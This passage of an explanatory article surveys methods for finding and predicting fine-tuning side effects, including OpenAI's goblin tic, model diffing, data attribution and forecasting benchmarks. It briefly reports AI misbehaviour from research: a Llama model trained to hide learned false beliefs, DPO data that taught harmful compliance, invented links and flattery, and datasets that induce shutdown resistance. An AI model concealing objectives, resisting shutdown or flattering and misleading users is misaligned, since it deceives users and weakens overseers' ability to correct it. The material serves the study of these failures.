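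A developer usually has more than one phrase in mind. Testing each of 10,000 words at the 5% level would give about 500 false alarms even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, and about half of them would look like increases in a word's use. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A word's p-value then has to be at most 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 4.6. The change in the example phrase would still be significant.

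Chandrahas's software offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method sorts the words by how improbable their results would be without a real change. The most improbable result has to meet Bonferroni's threshold, the next one 0.05/9,999, and so on until a word fails. Like Bonferroni's correction, it limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the expected share of false alarms among the words it flags. If it flags 100 words, the threshold for them is 100 × 0.05/10,000, or 0.0005, and about 5 of the 100 may be false alarms. This method is often the better choice for a first search, since someone will look at the flagged words anyway.

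Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences between models count as significant. Chandrahas ranked nine well-known models by their published scores on MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions, and tested the difference between every pair. After Holm's correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. The test could not compare the models question by question because only their total scores were public. A question-by-question comparison might have found more of the gaps significant.

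A more direct solution is to search all 10,000 words using one set of prompts, then test only the most suspicious words, say 50, using a fresh set. The threshold for each word in the second test is then 0.05/50, or 0.001. The fresh set also gives a fairer estimate of each change. Words that stand out in a long list do so partly by luck, so their rises in the first set are usually exaggerated.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

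In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for these words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

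OpenAI gives no absolute rates. ChatGPT produces so many answers that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison did not use the same prompts, and people may have asked about different things in the weeks after the launch. The level did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI did not look into it further for a few months.

OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that lets users choose the chatbot's tone. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked the model to be a playful mentor, accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained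 nearly 80 times as many mentions as any other response. If the word had merely become fashionable on the internet, its use should have risen more evenly across personalities.

OpenAI then examined the reward signals that scored the model's answers in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

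A difference in topic cannot explain this result, because both kinds of answer came from the same tasks. However, answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. The audit therefore doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores. This makes little difference to the habit, because training makes a high-scoring answer more probable as a whole, including any mention of goblins.

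The audit explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, so OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. For a rare word, an equal proportional rise means that training added about the same amount to its log-odds in both contexts. In the formula from the first section, nearly the whole push seems to have carried over to ordinary conversations. The goblins were less visible there because they started from a lower rate.

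The initial cause was a reward in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes SFT as part of a feedback loop that followed. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often. Some of its outputs then become example answers for SFT, which makes it still more likely to mention them. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found suspicious mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

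The evidence for SFT's role is weaker than the evidence for the reward's. Creature words in the SFT data show that the loop was possible, but OpenAI reports no comparison between models trained with and without those examples. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4. This fits the loop, but GPT-5.5's training started before anyone found the cause, so the old reward may also have contributed. SFT can teach the habit without any reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT alone to train models to mention goblins, each under one system prompt. How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt.

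OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something more like a goblin. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction does not change the model's weights, so the tendency is still there if someone removes the instruction.

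### Comparing outputs without a list of words

The goblin investigation began with one employee's suspicion about two words. Someone without such a suspicion could count every word and apply the corrections above, which would detect a change in how often a word like "goblin" appears, given enough answers. But word counts miss patterns that don't depend on particular words, such as a change in how answers are organized. SURF, the search tool described earlier, can find broader failures, but only the kinds that someone has included in its rubric.

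*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups words that occur in similar contexts and finds the groups that one model predicts better than another. One such group contains the "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another contains exclamation marks after emotional statements. Researchers don't have to specify these patterns in advance. However, the method compares how well the two models predict existing text, not how often each would write these patterns itself.

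Language models can also make the comparison. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from two models to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Their method then works as follows:

1. A language model reads both answers to a prompt and lists the differences between them.
2. A program groups differences with similar meanings.
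3. A language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".
4. An LLM judge checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It decides whether the behaviour is stronger in the answer from model A, in the one from model B, or in neither.

Neutral labels such as A and B hide which model was fine-tuned, because that information might bias the judge towards finding expected faults. The check on new prompts measures frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour in either model. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the behaviour is stronger in the predicted model. A hypothesis with no predictive value should have an accuracy of about 50%.

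Kempf and colleagues first tried this on a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had been fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The method found that the model gave harmful advice, with an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%. It also found that the model's answers had become much shorter, and a count confirmed this. They averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the other model. Another method, which compares answers using sparse autoencoder features, missed the change in length.

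A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed that the newer one used more tables, a change nobody had documented. Once this was known, plain counting could measure it. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the newer model's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. The share of answers with typeset formulas had also risen, from 5.2% to 11.1%. A judge seems best used as a source of ideas that a program can then check.

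Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma 2 model had learned to assume its users were women. They detected shorter and less detailed answers, and the judge-based method also detected more factual errors. These were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but not what it was meant to teach. Few of the WildChat prompts gave the model any occasion to express the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. Kempf and colleagues point out that no method that reads only outputs can find a difference that the outputs don't contain. Their accuracy figures also cover only the hypotheses that the method generated, so they don't measure how many differences it missed.

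### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for changes that have not yet appeared in its answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., October 2025) showed that examining these internals can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. At token position $j$, they subtracted one from the other and averaged over all the samples:

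$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j}$ and $h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}$ are the activations of the two models on sample $i$. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what fine-tuning has added everywhere. The researchers used two tests to interpret $\bar\delta_j$. In the first, they took a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, inserted a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ at the last token, and looked at which words the model predicted next. In the second, they added a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. A model that had learned false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary" in the first test. In the second, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote something like a baking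 manual.

To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5 the results for 33 fine-tuned models and asked it what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, while agents that could only chat with the two models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying the details was much harder. The agent with the results got a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agents got one for 1%.

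Minder and colleagues regard the trace as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting towards baking in every context. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activation that lies along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value from the original model. All three then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that almost any replacement disturbed it. The trace is therefore a kind of side effect, a slight shift towards the training topic in unrelated contexts.

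If the cause is that all the examples share a topic, more varied data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added different amounts of ordinary pretraining text. Even one part of ordinary text to ten parts of fine-tuning data reduced the trace substantially. With equal parts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of ordinary text brought the trace down to the normal level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was much smaller in the other two models.

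Ordinary fine-tuning often uses varied data from the start. The kind of training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so the 91% applies to narrowly trained models and can't be expected of a typical product. A model without a trace may still have side effects, and Minder and colleagues say they cannot be sure that mixing removes every problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing in chat data only partly removes such traces and makes the model's written reasoning less natural. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), other training details strongly affect how easily researchers can read a model's learned quirk from its internals.

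*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing logits, the raw scores for the next token, instead of activations. The method runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised most. It then counts which tokens come up most often. This can detect a word long before it becomes common enough to appear in samples. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every tested ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data, including 2:1.

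A second version of the method sorts the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python code, one group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The method detected this surface pattern even though nobody had looked for a format.

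The hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. Kocher and colleagues report finding tokens related to more than a third of the beliefs. The token "chocolate", for example, matches the belief that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them. But matching a token to a belief is much easier with the list of beliefs in hand. "Math" counts as a hit for the belief that reward models like answers that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult, and nobody would guess that belief from the word alone. The choice of text also matters, because words for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the texts were in Spanish or in several languages.

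These methods require both the original model and the fine-tuned one, so most outsiders who study commercial systems can't use them. It is also hard to say which method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that nobody has compared the methods that examine activations with those that examine the weights directly, and that the two groups score their results differently.

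A method that searches for small differences may also find some where none exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which describes another tool for comparing activations, therefore includes a null test, in which the tool compares models with no meaningful difference. The tool found no convincing features in that test, but it found features that affected behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models. The same precaution would work for an LLM judge. The judge should find no differences between two sets of answers from one unchanged model, and any it does list show how far to trust its other findings.

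## How a change is traced to training data, and whether it can be predicted

Data attribution is the task of finding the training examples that caused a model's behaviour. If a model mentions goblins too often, a developer can easily find examples that contain the word "goblin", but those examples may not have caused the behaviour. The standard way to check is to remove or alter the suspected examples, train the model again from the same starting point, and see whether the behaviour goes away. A good experiment also has a control that removes the same number of examples at random, because any change to the data can shift a model's behaviour a little.

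Few of the cases so far meet this standard. Murray and colleagues met it for two of Tülu 3's habits, but the counts from TURF alone do not meet it. OpenAI reported no such experiment for the goblins.

Retraining a model once for each of several hundred thousand examples would take too much compute, so researchers first need a faster way to rank the examples by how much they probably contributed to the change.

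### Influence functions

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into machine learning in 2017, estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Suppose that training has found the weights that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the loss. The best weights shift slightly, and so does any measurement $f$ of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of "goblin" in an answer about ovens. The rate of change is

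$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights, and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the measurement. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises when the weights move in a given direction, so its inverse shrinks movement in directions where the loss rises sharply. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted effect is the rate multiplied by $-1/N$.

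Without the Hessian, the formula would be a product of two gradients. An example would influence an answer to the extent that both depend on the same weights in the same way. The term $\mathcal{K}$ in the first section is based on the same idea.

The method requires so much computation and memory because of the Hessian, which for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. In 2023, Grosse and others at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating the Hessian. Even with this approximation, the method requires a gradient for every training example under consideration, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters.

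The estimates are also noisy. The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but fine-tuning usually stops well before any minimum, and a neural network's loss isn't bowl-shaped. The derivation also describes the removal of a single example, while a side effect often comes from thousands of examples that share a feature. Adding up their separate influences ignores that any one of them could produce the side effect if the others were removed.

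Recent methods mostly don't use the Hessian. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes several of them. TracIn adds up products of gradients over checkpoints saved during training. LESS adapts this approach to instruction data and to Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Xiao and Aranguri's own method compares activations instead of gradients.

### Ranking examples by their activations

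Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an Ai2 model trained with SFT and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, with 100 answers to each, it complied 7.63% of the time. After SFT alone, it almost never complied.

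Each of the 378,341 examples in the DPO data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. To find the ones responsible, Xiao and Aranguri ran both answers through the model as it was before DPO and averaged the activations in one layer over the tokens of each answer. The difference is a vector for the example $d$:

$$v_d = \bar a(x, y^+) - \bar a(x, y^-)$$

They made a probing vector for the behaviour in the same way. For each of 150 prompts that triggered it, they took the activations for a harmful answer by the new model and subtracted those for a harmless answer by the old one, then averaged the results. An example's score is the cosine between the probing vector and $v_d$. A high score means the example pushes the model in the direction it actually moved.

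They then removed the highest-ranked examples and repeated the whole DPO run. They also tried selecting examples with LESS, with an LLM judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers, and at random. For the last column of the table, they kept the examples but switched the labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one.

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
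|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Probing vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing fewer than 1% of the examples roughly halved harmful compliance when LESS or the judge chose them, but had little effect when they were chosen at random. The examples that LESS and the judge chose therefore helped cause the behaviour. Many of them were mislabelled, with compliance with a harmful request marked as the preferred answer and a refusal marked as the rejected one. GPT-4o had graded the answers when Ai2 built the dataset.

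It is less clear which ranking method is best. The probing vector has the lowest rate after 30,000 removals, but the rates for the three random removals varied from 6.67% to 8.18%. The paper's error margins come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. The 78% reduction from switching labels comes partly from switching itself, since switching labels at random also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Switching also lowered accuracy on grade-school maths from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever method was used to choose the examples.

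The probing vector's cost advantage is more certain. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs $30 in computing with the probing vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge.

They also used the vectors to search for changes they hadn't specified in advance. They computed the similarity between a few hundred random training examples and the model's changes on a few hundred user prompts, then grouped the similar ones. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to put section titles in bold, and another that it had taught it to write longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". SFT also produces surface patterns like these. However, Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model only to test the harmful compliance, so the link between these patterns and particular training examples remains a correlation.

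### Predicting the effects of preference data

The probing vector requires a model that already has the problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of models, tried to predict the changes before preference training. They used Dolci, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs and is the open data used to train Ai2's Olmo 3 models. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data.

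Their method measures which concepts are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. A program records which sparse autoencoder features are active on each answer and groups those that tend to be active together. For preference pair $i$ and feature group $R_m$, the score is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > \tau] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > \tau]\Big)$$

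where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are how often feature $g$ is active on the preferred and the rejected answer, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. A positive score means that the preferred answer shows more of the concept. The program also sorts the preference pairs into clusters $B_k$ according to the concepts in their answers, and compares each cluster with the rest of the data:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k}(u_{i,m})$$

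The subtraction is necessary because preferred answers may simply be longer, which makes almost any feature more likely to appear in them.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO on the data, sampled answers from the model before and after, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between groups ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version, which predicts what the model will learn to do on a particular kind of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because many kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

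The high $R^2$ of 0.9 was obtained on test prompts from Dolci itself, so it measures how well the data predicts behaviour on similar prompts, not on unrelated ones. It also applies to groups of features, and a language model and a human reader still have to work out what behaviour each group represents.

The method did find behaviours that few people would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own summary of the work, describes four:

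- DPO made models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially ones presented as fiction. In the responsible pairs, the preferred answer goes along with the fiction and the rejected one refuses. A model trained on the corrected data refused such requests and still gained about as much in general performance.
- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more links after DPO, almost all of them invented. Goodfire's corrections only partly reduced this.
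- The model began to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Its overall tendency to flatter barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed this. The corrections did not fully remove it either.
- The model became enthusiastic about writing a very specific kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die.

The first case is the most convincing when judged by retraining, though Ai2 (2026) says only that Goodfire traced part of the safety problem to Dolci's preference pairs. The links and the flattery are harder to interpret, because either the suspected pairs were only some of the causes or the corrections were too weak. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results, because it is building the method into a product. Outsiders can check the work, though, since Ai2 publishes the individual preference pairs, the intermediate checkpoints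 and the training recipes.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted habits on purpose. They rewrote 5% of the SFT answers to mention goblins and did the same in 5% of the preference pairs. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test prompts, ten times the share in the data. Inoculation prompting during DPO greatly reduced the habit, as did subtracting a score for goblins from the reward. Leaving the relevant tokens out of training was among the best remedies for the formatting that models pick up from Dolci, such as bold type, emojis and tables, but it worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

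### What would have to hold for SFT

Both methods were built for preference training. Xiao and Aranguri say nobody has tested their method on SFT, and Goodfire lists SFT as future work.

The main obstacle is that SFT data has no rejected answers. In a preference pair, the features that both answers share cancel out, and the remaining differences are roughly what training rewards. An SFT example has only one answer, and the model would have produced many of its features anyway. Training reinforces those features only weakly, so counting features in the example answers would overestimate their effect.

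The obvious substitute for a rejected answer is the model's own answer to the same prompt before fine-tuning. The methods would carry over to SFT only if the difference between the training answer and the model's own pointed in the direction SFT moves the model. There is some evidence for this. Xiao and Aranguri report that Runjin Chen and others (2025) found strong correlations between how far training data lies along the directions described earlier, for traits such as "evil", and how the model's personality shifts after fine-tuning. But those traits were chosen in advance, and a search for side effects also has to find habits nobody has thought of.

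The prediction would also have to hold on unrelated prompts, which the $R^2$ of 0.9 does not measure, even for DPO. An average over the whole dataset might be enough to predict a habit that spreads to every prompt. But a habit that depends on an accidental correlation, such as formal vocabulary leading to code, requires a prediction for a specific kind of prompt, and Goodfire's method was weaker at those.

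### A collection of datasets with surprising side effects

Methods for predicting side effects need to be tested on known cases, and until recently researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) published 6,575 such datasets in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Each has about 150 prompts with example answers, and training a model on it produces one of eight behaviours that the data does not obviously teach. Some of these behaviours are dangerous, such as encouraging drunk driving or resisting shutdown. Others are just odd, such as answering as if it were the nineteenth century or siding with the Trisolarans, the aliens in a science fiction novel.

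An automated search looked for data that produced the behaviour in Qwen3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, but that language models rated as ordinary and whose effect they failed to guess. One of the resulting datasets consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

The search produced 9,119 candidates, and Ye and colleagues kept those that still raised the behaviour above its normal rate when a stronger LLM judge scored the answers. With so many candidates, some must have passed by luck. The stronger judge could not correct for this because it scored the same stored answers as the first judge.

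Tests on other models are better evidence. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models on every dataset, two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% raised the behaviour significantly in all five. The share varied from 85% for the nineteenth-century behaviour to 55% for drunk driving. This suggests that most of the effects come from the content of the data, unlike those in subliminal learning. The most surprising datasets transferred less well. When none of three language models could pick the right behaviour from a list, 53% of the datasets had this effect in all five fine-tuned models, compared with 84% when the language models picked correctly.

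### Can people or models predict the effect?

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each participant read nine datasets, including an easy one as an attention check, and chose from the eight behaviours. Four participants failed the check, which left 168 predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made predictions for the same datasets.

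| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues had planned to use the stricter scoring. After the study, they found that most datasets cause several of the behaviours, so a researcher who predicted a real effect could be marked wrong for not naming the intended one. The more lenient scoring fixes this but raises the success rate of random guessing to 50%, because a dataset caused about half of the eight behaviours on average.

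The lenient scoring also makes GPT-5.6 Sol look better than it is. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study cause. Someone who always gave this answer, without reading any data, would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues think the behaviour is so common because the original model tends to meet questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning on almost any of the data makes it engage with the questions. If so, many of these cases begin with the model dropping a stock format for its answers. The stricter scoring better measures whether a forecaster can tell one dataset from another. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly ahead of the researchers there too, although they spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

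Ye and colleagues list further limits. The behaviours are often still rare after fine-tuning, though significantly more common than before. For some datasets, repeating the training does not reproduce the effect. All the datasets are synthetic and far smaller than those companies use, and the tests cover only single answers, not longer conversations.

### Forecasting from the data alone

Choosing from a list is easier than a developer's task, because the participants knew that every dataset caused at least one of the eight behaviours, whereas a developer has to predict whether a dataset will cause a problem at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions of this second kind. Each requires an estimate of the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given SFT dataset will make a given type of failure, such as sycophancy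 or deception, more common.

To get the answers, they fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, each typically with 1,000 examples, and tested the models with 200 multiple-choice questions on each of 16 failures. A failure counted as present if the model chose the bad option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than it would be after fine-tuning on harmless data. The test set had 426 cases, with the five strongest models and with datasets that the forecasters had not seen. The failure appeared in about 22% of these cases.

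Language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. The usual measure of these forecasts is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random case where the failure appears than to a random case where it does not. Guessing scores 0.5. The best of 17 leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653, and some did no better than guessing. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448.

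Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into four numbers and combining them with logistic regression:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and the weights come from fine-tuning runs on weaker models and other datasets. $\alpha$ is how often this type of failure appeared in those runs. A language model searches the dataset and writes a report on anything suspicious in it, and a second model rates how coherently the data pushes towards the failure. That rating is $\gamma$, and $B$ is the highest such rating for any of the failures. $b$ is how often the model chose the bad option before fine-tuning.

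This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801. On a version of the test where the failure appeared in half the cases, it was right 69.7% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134, a modest improvement on the score of about 0.17 from always answering 22%.

Most of the forecast depends on $B$, which is the same for every type of failure, so the system mainly predicts whether a dataset will do broad harm and is less informative about which harm. This fits the persona view fairly well, since a dataset that suggests a bad character should cause many kinds of failure at once. It may also reflect the benchmark, which mixes harmless datasets with ones written to teach a failure and ones in which up to half of the examples were altered to show one. A forecaster can do well on this mixture by recognizing the bad data.

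GPT-5.6 Sol's success on Ye's datasets is compatible with the poor results of unaided language models in Chen's test, because the tasks differed. Ye's task was to match a dataset to one of eight behaviours, while Chen's was to judge whether an effect would exceed a threshold in a particular model, which also depends on how strong the effect is. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers, it ranked the cases nearly as well as their own system (0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate.

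Chen and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to clean data before training. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and had a language model remove suspicious ones with the forecast as a guide. All 1,000 had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On the multiple-choice questions, this led to the smallest increase in bad answers in all four models they tested, though in one model filtering without the forecast did equally well. The comparison with randomly deleting the same number of conversations gave mixed results, so the filter may not have found the examples that mattered. In longer simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 behaved slightly better after training on the filtered data than on the full data, but the error bars overlapped.

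## Whether a learned pattern stays in the context where it was taught

Someone who correctly predicts that a dataset will cause a side effect still has to work out where it will appear. It could appear in every conversation, or only on prompts that look like the training data.

The three explanations of side effects differ on whether a learned pattern stays in its original context. An accidental correlation should affect responses only where its cue is present, while an inferred character should appear in responses to all sorts of prompts, because a trait such as dishonesty isn't tied to a particular cue. A change of format or style could stay in context or spread. The model that answered "True" to trivia questions used its format everywhere, while Tülu 3 gave one-word answers mainly to prompts in a certain layout.

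A learned pattern can stay in the context where it was taught or spread beyond it, as two cases from earlier sections show. In the two-mode test, the student reasoned badly only under the tag that had marked the teacher's answers. But ChatGPT also mentioned goblins more often in conversations without the personality prompt to which the reward applied.

### A test with three sets of prompts

To find out which of these has happened, one can measure the pattern rate before and after fine-tuning on three sets of prompts:

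1. new prompts like those in the training data, to check that the model has learned the pattern at all
2. unrelated prompts with nothing in them from training
3. the same unrelated prompts with a cue from training added, such as its system prompt or its layout

If the rate rises by a similar amount on all three sets, the pattern has spread. If it rises on the first and third sets but not on the second, the cue controls it. If it rises only on the first, something else, perhaps the topic, confines it. The original model must be tested with the cue as well, because a system prompt about pirates will make any model produce some pirate talk.

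The third set is easy to forget. Researchers who train with one system prompt and test with another may find a low rate of the behaviour and conclude that the model learned little, when it has learned the behaviour but produces it mainly under the training prompt.

### Changing the layout of maths problems

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, tested whether a learned habit depends on the layout of the training prompts. They used two layouts that differ only in their labels, with "Question:" and "Answer:" in one and "Problem:" and "Result:" in the other.

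They started from three base models, because chat models are already biased towards certain layouts. They first trained each model to answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions with a single letter, in one of the two layouts. Then they trained it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions, in either the same layout or the other one. Finally, they tested it on MMLU in the layout used for its MMLU training, counting how often it still answered with a letter as instructed. Before the maths training, every model did so at least 99.9% of the time.

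| Layout of the MMLU training | Model | After maths in the same layout (%) | After maths in the other layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question/Answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Question/Answer | Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8 | 99.5 |
| Question/Answer | Qwen3 4B | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| Problem/Result | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86.0 | 99.0 |
| Problem/Result | Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4 | 99.3 |
| Problem/Result | Qwen3 4B | 88.4 | 96.1 |

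Changing two labels prevented nearly all of the damage in the layout the model had used for MMLU, but the damage appeared in the layout used for maths instead. Qwen3 4B learned to give letters in the Question/Answer layout and maths in the Problem/Result layout. It then answered MMLU questions in the Problem/Result layout with a letter only 13.3% of the time. All the models learned the maths in every arrangement, so weaker training cannot explain the result.

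Before the maths training, that model had given letters 99.97% of the time in the Problem/Result layout, although it had been trained on them only in the other layout. The labels began to affect its answers only after it had learned a competing habit under the second set of labels.

Ren and colleagues also tested chat models, using 50,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset whose solutions put the final answer in a typeset box, which is easy to count. They gave the models all 14,042 MMLU test questions in both layouts and told them to return only a letter.

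| Model | Maths training | Boxed answers, Question/Answer prompts (%) | Boxed answers, Problem/Result prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Standard | 53.3 | 60.3 |
| | Problem/Result layout | 26.2 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Standard | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| | Problem/Result layout | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| | Standard | 67.6 | 70.0 |
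| | Problem/Result layout | 53.0 | 79.7 |

The pattern stayed only partly in the context where it was taught. Training in the Problem/Result layout made the box much more common under those labels, but without them a quarter of Qwen3 4B's answers still had a box, as did more than half of the smallest model's.

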